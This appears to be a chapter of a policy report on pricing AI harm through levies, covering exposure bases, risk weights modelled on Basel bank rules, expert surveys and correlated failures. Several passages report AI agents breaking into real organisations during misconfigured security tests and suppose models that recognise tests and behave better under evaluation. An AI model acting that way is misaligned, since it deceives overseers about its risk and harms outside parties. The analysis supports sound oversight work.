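Revenue's advantage is that it is familiar. Faivre and Cen stress that firms already know how to file tax returns and governments already know how to audit them. But it is hard to separate AI from the rest of a company's business. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind search results counts as AI-related if the searches indirectly supply data for training models. With revenue, similarly, it isn't obvious how much of Google's search income to attribute to the AI summary in Wolf River's lawsuit.

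Revenue is also only loosely related to harm. A free chatbot can mislead people as easily as a paid one. If a developer halves its price and customers use the product twice as much, revenue stays the same while exposure doubles.

A count of users would include people who pay nothing. But it would count someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same as someone who runs a thousand agents all day. Developers would also pay less per unit of harm for serving a few heavy users than for serving many light ones. Counting users is also harder than it sounds, as the European Union found with its platform fee.

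### Agent hours, permissions and reach

Agents do harm by acting, so a regulator might count how long they act. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, set out how the danger builds up. If *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step and the agent takes *T* steps before anyone reviews its work, then

**chance of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>**

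If the chance of a harmful action at each step, *h*, is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1 per cent over ten steps, 10 per cent over 100 and 63 per cent over 1,000. The average number of harmful actions is *h* × *T*, where *T* is the number of steps, so it rises in proportion to *T*. Steps therefore pass the proportionality test as long as *h* and the damage per harmful action stay the same.

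Hours are a poorer measure of exposure than steps, because a faster model takes more steps in an hour and an agent waiting for a reply takes none. Measuring exposure in agent hours instead of recorded actions is like measuring a car's exposure in years instead of miles. Reliable logs of agents' actions would serve the same purpose as the device that records a lorry's mileage, but the deployer would often have to keep them, because its own software carries out the actions.

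The damage from each action depends on what the agent can access. Nagaraj and Lee compare an agent's reach, which they call its blast radius, with the amount a borrower owes a bank at default. Banks count part of each unused credit line in that amount, because a struggling borrower may draw on it. Nagaraj and Lee argue that an agent's dormant permissions can likewise come into use under stress.

Suppose an agent normally moves $20,000 a day but has authority to move $5 million. If a regulator defined reach as the amount normally moved plus 10 per cent of the unused authority, the agent's reach would be $518,000. If the deployer lowered the limit to $200,000, it would fall to $38,000. Reach is unusual among these bases because the charge falls when someone takes a sensible precaution, even if the agent does as much useful work as before.

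Reach is also the hardest base to collect data on. Deployers set the permissions, so a developer would depend on reports from thousands of customers, who might describe their agents as more restricted than they are. An agent may also have access to medical records as well as money, so a regulator that wants to send one bill needs a fixed exchange rate between different kinds of harm. Nagaraj and Lee warn that such a rate "hides a value judgement inside a constant". Their paper also suggests a register that sorts agents into tiers by autonomy, reach and how easily someone can reverse their actions. Tiers would require less precision, although a deployer near a boundary would have a strong reason to argue for the lower tier.

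### How the choice of base divides a levy

The choice of exposure measure can matter more to a developer than the rate. For example, a government might want to collect $1 billion a year from two developers. Developer A runs a cheap, popular chatbot, and Developer B sells agents to businesses.

| Exposure base | A's share | B's share | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 90% | 10% | $900 million | $100 million |
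| Revenue | 60% | 40% | $600 million | $400 million |
| Agent hours | 10% | 90% | $100 million | $900 million |

Each developer has $800 million a year at stake in the choice between tokens and agent hours, so A would lobby for hours and B for tokens, each with a respectable argument.

Suppose the government somehow knew that chatbots cause 20 per cent of the harm, in proportion to tokens, and agents cause the other 80 per cent, in proportion to agent hours. A would then be responsible for 26 per cent of the harm and should pay $260 million. A levy on tokens would overcharge it by $640 million and one on revenue by $340 million, while one on agent hours would undercharge it by $160 million.

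Insurers handle mixed risks like this by charging on several bases at once. A commercial policy may charge for liability based on sales and for buildings based on their insured value, then add the two charges. The government could likewise raise $200 million from tokens and $800 million from agent hours, and A would pay the right amount. But the government would first have to know the 20:80 split, and nobody yet has the loss data to establish one.

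### A fee on nuclear capacity

Operators of American nuclear plants paid an indemnity fee in return for government cover above their private insurance. The fee was a fixed multiple of each plant's maximum power output, a measure that left little room for dispute.

An inspector could check a plant's maximum output, and the operator could not easily disguise it. But the fee did not depend on how much of its capacity the plant used, and running the plant more carefully did not lower the fee.

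Training compute has much the same strengths and weaknesses, because the developer sets it before deploying the model. Trout still recommends effective compute as the base for his AI fee, and relies on the experts' risk estimates to reward safety. If those estimates depended only on the size of the training run, his fee would have the same fault he finds in the nuclear fee.

### The European fee on users

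The platform fee under the Digital Services Act varies with use. The European Commission estimates what its supervision will cost in the coming year and divides the sum among the services it supervises. Under the Commission's 2023 regulation, each service's share depends on its number of users and on how many days of the year it was subject to the fee.

The total reflects the cost of supervision, not the harm the services do. The European Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to pay for its work in 2025, according to europe.pub. The Commission's accounts show that the work covered by the fee cost €42.56 million, about half of it for staff. The sums are small for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The company expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

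The way the Commission counted users led to a court case. When it set the first fees in 2023, it found that companies counted their users by different methods and that some claimed confidentiality. It decided it could not reliably compare their figures in the time available, so it took data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures or asked them for more information.

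In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union annulled the Commission's decision setting TikTok's fee because the Commission had put the method for estimating users in an annex to that decision. The Commission had good reason to use a common method, since the fee depends on each service's number of users relative to the others. But the method was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The court was not persuaded by the Commission's reply that it might then have to amend the legislation every year as ways of estimating users improved.

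Meta won a parallel case on the same day, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). Both companies still had to pay. The court had found nothing wrong with the obligation itself, so it kept the decisions in force for up to twelve months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt a proper method.

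*EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in August, almost a year later, that services still lacked a clear method for counting users and that court challenges were pending. The count affects the fee and also determines which services the Commission supervises directly.

An AI charge would face a harder version of this dispute. The European fee divides a fixed total, so if every service's count were 20 per cent too high, all the shares would stay the same. A corrective charge multiplies each developer's exposure by a rate, so the same error would make every developer pay 20 per cent too much. The regulator would have to defend each developer's absolute count as well as how the counts compare. Settling the counting method in law before sending the first bill would also be wise, even though AI products change so quickly that the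 method would need frequent revision.

### Why harm may not grow with use

Multiplying exposure by a fixed rate assumes that twice the exposure brings twice the expected harm. This is roughly right for false search summaries, but it may be wrong for a new and dangerous capability.

Suppose no available model can help an amateur attack a power grid. Then one developer releases a model that can, and the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from zero to 1 per cent. When a second developer releases an equally capable model, the chance rises only to 1.2 per cent, because most people who wanted such help could already get it. If an attack would cost $50 billion, the first release adds $500 million a year of expected harm and the second adds $100 million. But if both developers sell the same number of tokens, they pay the same amount under a charge on tokens.

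A regulator could respond by charging more for models that go beyond the best one already available, so the first developer to reach a new level would pay more than those that follow. One drawback is that a developer's bill would depend on its rivals' release dates. Two developers about to release similar models would each have a reason to let the other go first, though a government that wanted to slow the race might welcome that.

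A more serious problem is that followers may have weaker safeguards. Attackers would then prefer the follower's model, and it could add more danger than the first. The argument also doesn't extend to accidents. A second payment agent that sends money to the wrong accounts adds its own losses, whatever the first one does. A discount for followers therefore makes sense only for misuse, and only where the follower's safeguards are at least as good as the first developer's. This reasoning is theoretical, and the figures in the example are invented.

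### Agents under test and in internal use

Some AI systems harm outsiders before they have any customers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them for internal use, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In the same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test.

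A charge based on customers' use would have missed these tests because they involved no sales. A charge based on training compute would have counted the models but not what their developers did with them afterwards.

A regulator could instead count every hour in which an agent has tools that might affect the outside world, whether a customer or the developer is running it. The cloud records that Irwin and colleagues describe could help, because these records also cover a developer's own work on rented computers. But charging the full rate for tests would discourage developers from looking for dangers before release, when they are easiest to fix.

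An exemption for tests that are sealed off from the internet would avoid this. But a developer may believe a misconfigured test is sealed when it is not, so an outside inspector would have to confirm the seal. Alternatively, the regulator could accept the developer's word and collect the full charge for the whole series of tests if an agent got out. That would give the developer a reason to check its own settings, but only if the regulator found out about the escape.

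### Models whose use nobody can count

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. When others run such an open-weight model, its developer cannot see how many tokens it produces, how many people use it or what permissions its agents have.

Developers of open-weight models have the same difficulty measuring use as manufacturers have counting their products in use, a number McClenahan calls generally "impossible to determine". Insurers use manufacturers' sales instead, but an open-weight model may have no sales. Downloads are a weak substitute because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. The model may also stay in use for years after its release, as a lawnmower may after it is sold.

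The chatbot in the first section handled 50 million units of traffic a year, and its developer paid $5 million. If an open-weight model handled the same traffic on other people's computers and did the same harm, its developer would pay nothing. If the charge made the closed model more expensive, deployers would have a reason to switch to the open one. The charge would then collect less money without reducing the harm.

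Irwin and colleagues treat self-hosted models as a central problem for a token tax, because a company that runs a model on its own machines makes no purchase to tax. They call for research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can show how its owner uses it. A register would at best show who was able to run a large model, not what the model did.

Companies that run open models for paying customers could count tokens as closed developers do. A regulator could charge these companies, but they may have had no part in training the model, and private use would still go uncounted.

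The other possibility is to charge the developer once, when it publishes the weights, based on training compute or tested capability. Such a charge would be even less responsive than the nuclear fee, because a developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied, whereas an operator can shut down a dangerous plant. But the developer would know the bill before publishing, while it could still release a less dangerous model or withhold the weights.

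## How risk weights are set and gamed

Once a regulator has chosen what to count, it has to decide how dangerous each unit is. Bank regulators have faced the same decision about loans since 1988. They began with a fixed table of weights and later let large banks supply their own estimates.

### Expected loss on a loan

Banks calculate the average loss on a loan from three factors:

**expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default**

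Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank cannot recover if the borrower fails to repay, and exposure at default is the amount the borrower then owes. Suppose a company owes €1 million and has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting this year. If the bank could recover 60 per cent of the debt, it would lose €400,000 in a default, so its expected loss is 2 per cent of that, or €8,000.

The bank covers the €8,000 expected loss through the interest it charges. Capital has to absorb much larger losses, so regulators put the same factors into another formula that estimates a loss the bank should exceed only once in 1,000 years. A loan's risk weight therefore reflects how much the loan adds to the bank's losses in a very bad year. An AI charge meant only to influence developers' decisions could be based on the expected loss alone.

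### Expected harm from an agent

As the first section mentioned, Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to AI agents:

**expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach**

Suppose the chance of a harmful action is one in a million at each step, and the agent takes 1,000 steps before anyone reviews its work. The formula for repeated steps in the previous section then gives about a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one harmful action. Doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles this chance under that formula, although Nagaraj and Lee write that it more than doubles it.

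Severity depends on how much of the damage people can undo. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the size of the harm by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the deployer detects 90 per cent of harms in time and repairs 80 per cent of those, it reverses 72 per cent of all harms, which leaves 28 per cent of the severity.

If the agent has access to $5 million, and an unrepaired harmful action would destroy all of it, the expected harm is 0.1 per cent × 28 per cent × $5 million, or $1,400 for each run of 1,000 steps. Perfect detection would reduce this to $1,000.

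Detection does not reduce expected harm if nobody can repair the damage. When an agent leaks medical records, for example, the chance of repair is zero. If such a leak did $5 million of damage and happened once in 1,000 runs, the expected harm would be $5,000 a run with or without monitoring. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that irreversible harm calls for prevention, such as removing the agent's access to the records. A regulator that gave a discount for monitoring would have to limit it to reversible harms.

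### Which factors a regulator can measure

A regulator could work out reach from agents' permissions, if deployers report them honestly. It could test detection and repair by planting harmless errors in an agent's work and counting how many the deployer catches and corrects.

The chance of a harmful action is much harder to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million steps, a tester would have to observe about three million steps without a harmful action. A large developer could afford this, since it is only 3,000 runs of 1,000 steps. But the tester would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model, and the result wouldn't apply when attackers were trying to make the model act harmfully.

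Nagaraj and Lee use only illustrative numbers in their paper, and they describe estimating real values as the central open problem.

Even good measurements of each factor can mislead a regulator that multiplies their averages. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from monitoring and may gain access to more accounts, so all three factors rise together. In this invented example, an attacker interferes with one run in 100:

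| Type of run | Share of runs | Chance of harmful action | Severity left after repair | Reach | Expected harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 28% | $1 million | $280 |
| Under attack | 1% | 10% | 80% | $5 million | $400,000 |

The average harm across all runs is about $4,280. If the regulator averaged each factor separately and then multiplied the three averages, it would get only about $590.

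Multiplying the averages of the risk factors understates expected harm if attacks make all the factors worse, a problem bankers call wrong-way risk. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages, though the size of the error depends on the values they chose. Attackers interfered with only 3 per cent of the simulated episodes, but with 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent. A regulator would therefore do better to estimate harm separately for ordinary use and for attacks, and then combine the two estimates.

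### A table of fixed weights

The simplest way to set risk weights is for regulators to publish them. The Basel accords, a set of international banking rules, began this way in 1988. Cash had a weight of zero, claims on banks in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) 20 per cent, home mortgages 50 per cent and ordinary company loans 100 per cent. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight and needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the total. A €1 million mortgage required €40,000 of capital, while a company loan of the same size required €80,000.

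Anyone could check the calculation, but a struggling manufacturer had the same risk weight as a sound one while paying more interest. Banks could therefore earn more by lending to riskier companies without needing more capital.

A table for AI would create the same temptation within each category, whether the table set a charge or the rates of the risk-weighted token reserve. In the first section's example, the payment agent had a weight of 20, which fell to 8 when a person approved large transfers. If the table had a single row for payment agents, the developer would pay the same with or without human approval. The regulator could add a row for agents with approval, but it would need evidence to set the weight for each new row.

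### What banks did with their own models

The second Basel accord, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models to estimate their borrowers' chances of default. A regulatory formula then turned each estimate into a risk weight. This was meant to fix the crude table, but it also gave banks a reason to prefer low estimates. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) shows that lowering a typical borrower's estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent cuts the weight from 90 to 75 per cent. With an 8 per cent capital requirement, this would reduce the capital a bank needs for a $100 million loan from $7.2 million to $6 million.

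German supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and to check an approved model against actual defaults every year. They approved models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected the capital required for only some of its loans.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay as a natural experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 had chosen to use their own models, and those banks reported estimates for both kinds of loan. The economists looked for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, with only one of the loans already under an approved model. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year.

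For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected the bank's capital requirement, which reduced that requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. In every year from 2008 to 2012, companies with loans under approved models defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. Estimates for loans whose models were still awaiting approval were about right or slightly too high. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for the loans under approved models by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

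The banks also charged higher interest on loans under approved models, 8.8 per cent on average compared with 7.9 per cent on the others. This suggests they knew these loans were risky. The estimates were lowest for banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain.

A regulator looking for obvious manipulation would probably have missed the problem. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to an approved model. The error was largest in loans made after the reform. The approved models were also better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, so a model can rank risks well while understating all of them. The economists think the banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not accuse them of fraud.

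Plosser and Santos made a similar comparison in the United States, using 14,870 syndicated loans, which several lenders share, between 2010 and 2013. They measured the default estimates of 15 large banks against the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, while another's were 69 per cent above it.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported less risk. Banks with a capital ratio one percentage point lower gave default estimates 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, default estimates differed between banks by as much as one percentage point, which Plosser and Santos say could change risk-weighted assets by 33 per cent. Slides on the research, which have the same title, give the possible reduction as 20 per cent.

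The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times, so it does not seem to arise only because banks with little capital worry less about risk than their rivals. The link was also stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to contradict a low estimate. Plosser and Santos did not test the estimates against later defaults, so their results show that banks disagreed in a self-serving direction but not which bank was right.

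*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) found signs of the same behaviour in annual accounts from 115 banks in 21 countries. After regulators approved a bank's models, its average risk weight fell by 2.9 percentage points. That raised the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital.

Safer lending or better measurement could also lower the average weight, and these explanations are harder to separate using banks' accounts than using two estimates for one borrower. Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore looked at where the weight fell most, and found that it was at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers and where each supervisor oversaw many such banks. Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose before the failure at those without approved models. It did not rise at those with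 approved models, and it fell at the weakly capitalised ones among them.

The reform also favoured large banks. Only they could afford the new approach, and Behn and colleagues found that the banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the rest. An AI charge based on developers' own models could likewise favour the largest developers, because they could hire staff to justify a lower rate while small developers paid the standard rate.

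### The output floor

Regulators became openly suspicious of the banks' models. *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs* reports that Hoenig of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges riskier banks higher premiums, called the approach "usually gamed pretty easily".

The Basel Committee's *High-level summary of Basel III reforms* (2017) describes an output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* explains that a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights and €60 billion under its own models, the floor raises the second figure to €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the bank needs €5.8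 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

The Basel Committee reported that the floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom planned to apply the package by January 2027. The whole package is estimated to raise capital requirements for 84 large banks by 2.1 per cent, based on data from the end of 2024, according to *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*.

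At the standard weight of 20, the payment agent's developer owes $10 million a year. With human approval of large transfers, the developer's own risk model supports a weight of 8, which reduces the charge to $4 million. A floor of 72.5 per cent of the standard charge would raise that to $7.25 million. If the developer had exaggerated the benefit of human approval, the floor would recover some of the undercharge. But if the benefit is real, the floor cuts the reward for it from $6 million to $2.75 million, so a safeguard that cost $4 million would no longer be worth adding. If the regulator can check a safeguard, it could avoid this problem by including the safeguard in the standard table, which would lower the floor too.

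In a theoretical paper for the European Central Bank, Colliard shows that banks constrained by a floor lend less, which raises interest rates and encourages other banks to adopt optimistic models. Instead of a floor, he would sometimes penalise banks that report low weights. An AI regulator could similarly charge a developer extra if its systems caused far more harm than its risk model had predicted. That would work for frequent harms such as mistaken payments, but not for a disaster that bankrupted the developer.

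### The case for unweighted ratios

Some economists would rather replace risk weights with a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, however risky those assets are. Miller (2024), in *ChatGPT 4.0 on Simple, Higher Regulatory Capital Requirements*, favours a leverage ratio of 15 per cent. He and a co-author estimated that, after the third Basel accord, capital rules made up at least a fifth of the words in the regulations of two American bank regulators. A rule setting a single ratio would be far shorter, and banks' risk models would not affect how much capital it required.

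Under an unweighted capital ratio, €100 million of government bonds would require as much capital as €100 million of loans to struggling companies, so a bank that wanted higher returns would have a reason to replace the bonds with the loans. Banks can also distort an unweighted ratio by overstating what their assets are worth. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite Huizinga and Laeven, who found that banks did this with mortgage-backed securities.

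The evidence on whether the risk-weighted or unweighted ratio better predicts failure is mixed. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10*, which Mariathasan and Merrouche wrote before their 2013 paper, compared the two ratios among banks under the second Basel accord. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, but the unweighted ratio was more reliable when that risk was high.

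This supports using both ratios in banking, but the argument for an unweighted charge is weaker in AI. On two loans of the same size, a bank can lose at most the same amount. A million tokens from a chatbot and a million from an agent with access to a power grid have no such common limit on the harm they can cause. An unweighted AI charge would be simple but badly mispriced. A short table of widely different weights would keep most of the simplicity.

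### Asking experts

A regulator could also base the weights on the judgement of people outside the company, as in Trout's proposed fee on training runs. The government would survey both developers and outside experts regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. It would separately estimate the damage from each disaster. Developers that had not taken part in the latest survey could not train a new frontier model.

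The disaster may never happen, so the government can't rely on the outcome to show which experts were right. Trout would instead pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted.

Suppose the government asks ten experts whether the yearly chance of a particular disaster is above one in 1,000. Each expert answers yes or no, then predicts what share of the group will answer yes. Four experts answer yes, and each predicts a share of 35 per cent. The other six answer no, and each predicts 10 per cent.

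The average prediction is that 20 per cent will answer yes, but 40 per cent do. "Yes" is therefore twice as common as predicted, while "no" is three-quarters as common, at 60 per cent rather than 80. The experts who answered yes receive the larger payment, even though they are a minority. Prelec's full formula uses logarithms and a different kind of average, and it also rewards accurate predictions, but "yes" would still score higher here.

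The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen worrying evidence assumes that some colleagues have seen it too, and that people who haven't seen it will underestimate how many have. If the experts know roughly what each side will predict, they can work out which answer is likely to pay more:

| Expert's real opinion | Share she expects to answer yes | Average prediction she expects | Expected ratio for "yes" | Expected ratio for "no" |
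|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 18.75% | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| No | 10% | 12.5% | 0.80 | 1.03 |

Each expert expects to earn more by answering honestly if she thinks most of the others will do the same. If all ten agreed to answer no and to predict that half would answer yes, "no" would be twice as common as predicted, so they would all be well paid for a false answer. Trout suggests heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. He would also forbid participants from polling experts just before the official survey, because their predictions would then reflect the poll instead of their own knowledge.

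Developers have a stronger reason to lie than the other experts do, because the survey determines their fees. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and 20 respondents put its yearly chance at 1 per cent on average, so the fee is $1 billion. A developer that agrees with the 1 per cent figure but reports zero lowers the average to 0.95 per cent and saves $50 million. To outweigh that saving, the payment for honesty would have to be worth more than $50 million to the developer.

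To solve this problem, Trout suggests that the government could either make the payments much larger or ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee. Under the second option, developers could still lower everyone's fees by agreeing to understate the risk, but each would be tempted to break the agreement to raise its rivals' fees. Trout sees this temptation as a protection against collusion, but it could also lead developers to exaggerate the danger. He would limit developers' influence by making sure the vast majority of respondents are independent experts.

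Experts can answer honestly and still be wrong, and if most of them share a mistaken assumption, the method pays them for sincerely reporting it. Trout says that the available studies agree with the theory but that more tests are needed. Expert surveys would be most useful for disasters that have never happened, because neither regulators nor developers have records of them. For mistaken payments, actual losses would be better evidence than expert opinion.

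### Setting weights from safety tests

Developers and outside researchers already test whether models can carry out dangerous tasks and how often they misbehave. These safety evaluations seem a natural basis for risk weights, but their results are hard to turn into a price.

A bank with 10,000 similar loans and a true default rate of 2 per cent sees about 200 defaults a year. If it had estimated 1 per cent, the mistake would soon be obvious. AI developers have no comparable record of large losses.

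A test also supplies only one of the numbers needed to set a charge. Suppose a model completes 30 per cent of simulated cyberattacks. The regulator would still need to estimate how many people will try to use the model this way, how often they will get past its safeguards and how much damage a successful attack will do. If each of these three estimates were too low by a factor of three, the charge would be too low by a factor of 27, even if the test were accurate.

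AI models also change too quickly for the checks that German supervisors applied to banks. A bank needed three years of experience, but leading developers often replace a model within months, so few models would still be in wide use after three years. Results from an older model are useful only if its successor behaves in much the same way, which is hard to know without testing the successor.

The most serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it does in real use. Nagaraj and Lee warned in August 2026 that this has no equivalent in banking. Suppose an agent takes two harmful actions per million steps in real use, but recognises 90 per cent of its tests and takes no harmful actions in those. Testers will measure 0.2 harmful actions per million steps, and a weight based on that figure will be a tenth of what it should be. Running more of the same tests would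 only make the regulator more confident in the wrong number. By comparison, the German banks' estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower than other estimates for the same borrowers. The 90 per cent figure is illustrative, because Nagaraj and Lee do not measure how often models recognise tests.

One proposed response to this uncertainty, and to attackers who adapt, is to replace a single probability with a range of possible attackers. The method calculates the expected harm from each attacker, subtracts a penalty that rises with the cost of the attack, and uses the highest result. Suppose a cheap attack has an expected harm of $4,000 and a penalty of $500, while an expensive one has an expected harm of $20,000 and a penalty of $18,000. The results are $3,500 for the cheap attack and $2,000 for the expensive one, so the method uses $3,500. This avoids relying on past frequencies, but somebody still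 has to list the attackers and set the penalties.

Testers can also be wrong about a test's conditions, as in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests. If they don't know what an agent can reach, they are testing a different situation from the one the regulator wants to price.

A developer whose charge depended on test results would have the same incentive as the banks to make the results look good. It could choose favourable tests or train its model to pass them. Economists discovered the banks' bias largely because several banks had assessed the same borrower. A regulator could create a similar check by paying two independent teams to test the same model and comparing their results. Nagaraj and Lee borrow a principle from American bank supervision that would help the regulator choose the teams. Under this principle, reviewers need the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them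 and enough influence to get them fixed.

Even then, tests would be better at ranking systems than at estimating their harm in dollars. If one system's safeguard stops 98 per cent of test attacks and another's stops 80 per cent, the regulator has some reason to give the first system a lower risk weight, even without knowing how much damage either safeguard prevents.

A bad test result is also more informative than a good one. A model that carries out an attack in a realistic test can do it, whereas a model that fails may have recognised the test or needed better instructions. A regulator could therefore raise a weight on a bad result alone, but require more than a good result before lowering one. For a payment agent, the additional requirement could be a transfer limit built into the bank's software, which an inspector can check without relying on how the agent behaves.

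## How correlated failures change the losses

A risk weight sets the charge for one system at a time, but an insurer or compensation fund has to pay for all the failures in a year. Losses that share a cause tend to occur together. This correlation doesn't change the average yearly bill, but it makes the worst years much more expensive.

### Why pooling works and when it stops

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployments of an AI model, each at a different company and each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, 100 will fail a year. If the failures are independent, the number will almost always be between 70 and 130, so the insurer can charge slightly more than the average cost and be confident that it can pay every claim.

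Let *n* be the number of deployments, *p* the chance that each one fails, and *r* the correlation between any two failures. The correlation is 0 if one failure tells the insurer nothing about another, and 1 if the two deployments always fail together. Then

**variance of the share that fails = *p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*]**

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how much the share typically differs from its average of 1 per cent.

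| Deployments in the pool | Standard deviation if *r* = 0 | Standard deviation if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |

When losses are uncorrelated, the average loss per deployment varies one-tenth as much in a pool 100 times larger. If the correlation between deployments' losses is 0.1, expanding the pool beyond 100 deployments barely reduces the variation, and even in an infinitely large pool the average loss would vary as much as it does across ten independent deployments.

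### The cost of a very bad year

A fund also needs to know how many deployments could fail in the worst year out of 1,000. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek derived a formula for this kind of problem in bank lending, and bank regulators use a version of it to turn a default estimate into a risk weight.

Applied to AI, his model gives each deployment a hidden score, and the deployment fails if its score falls below a threshold. The score combines a factor that all deployments share, such as the quality of the latest model update, with a factor of its own, such as the deployer's safeguards:

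**score = √ρ × shared factor + √(1 − ρ) × own factor**

Both factors follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of any two deployments. In a very large pool, the share that fails in a once-in-1,000-years year is

**Φ( [Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)] / √(1 − ρ) )**

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If *p* is 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about −2.33, while Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. With a latent correlation of 0.2, the expression inside Φ is about −1.056, so the failed share is 14.6 per cent.

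| Latent correlation, ρ | Correlation between failures, *r* | Share that fails in a once-in-1,000-years year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 42% |

The correlation *r* is much smaller than ρ because most deployments don't fail in most years, so even two with closely related scores seldom fall below the threshold together. If a regulator confused the two and put an *r* of 0.12, measured from insurance claims, into the formula as ρ, it would expect 9 per cent of deployments to fail in the very bad year rather than the true figure of 42 per cent.

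For most company loans, the Basel rules assume a latent correlation between 0.12 and 0.24. Records of AI losses are too sparse to support a similar figure.

Even a correct value of *r* doesn't determine how bad the worst year will be. With *p* at 1 per cent and *r* at 0.1, Vasicek's model predicts that about 37 per cent of deployments fail in that year. But the same values also fit a case where 0.9 per cent of deployments fail in ordinary years and, about once in 990 years, every deployment fails at once. A fund that could pay for 37 per cent of deployments would be far too small if they all failed.

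A corrective charge based on expected loss does not need to be adjusted for correlation, because the average harm from 10,000 deployments is the sum of the average harm from each, whether or not they fail together. Correlation does matter for a charge that has to cover payments to victims or keep the developer solvent.

### A shock that every agent shares

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for a fleet of agents built on one AI model. In their mathematical set-up, each agent does some harm for reasons of its own, and these harms are independent with a finite variance. Occasionally a common shock, such as a bad update or an attack that works on every copy of the model, adds harm of size *M* to the average agent. Let *s* be the chance of a shock in each period, μ the average ordinary harm, and *w* the share of periods that count as the tail. If *s* is no greater than *w*, then as the fleet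 grows, the average harm per agent in the worst periods approaches

***M* × *s*/*w* + μ**

The average harm over all periods is only *M* × *s* + μ. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which the ordinary harm is 0.15 and a shock, which has a 3 per cent chance of occurring, adds 1. Shocks occur in three-fifths of the worst 5 per cent of periods, so the average harm in those periods is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75, compared with 0.18 over all periods. A simulation of 2,048 agents gave an average of 0.752 for the worst 5 per cent. Without the shock, that average would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew. The numbers are invented, and the simulation confirms only the mathematics, not how real agents behave.

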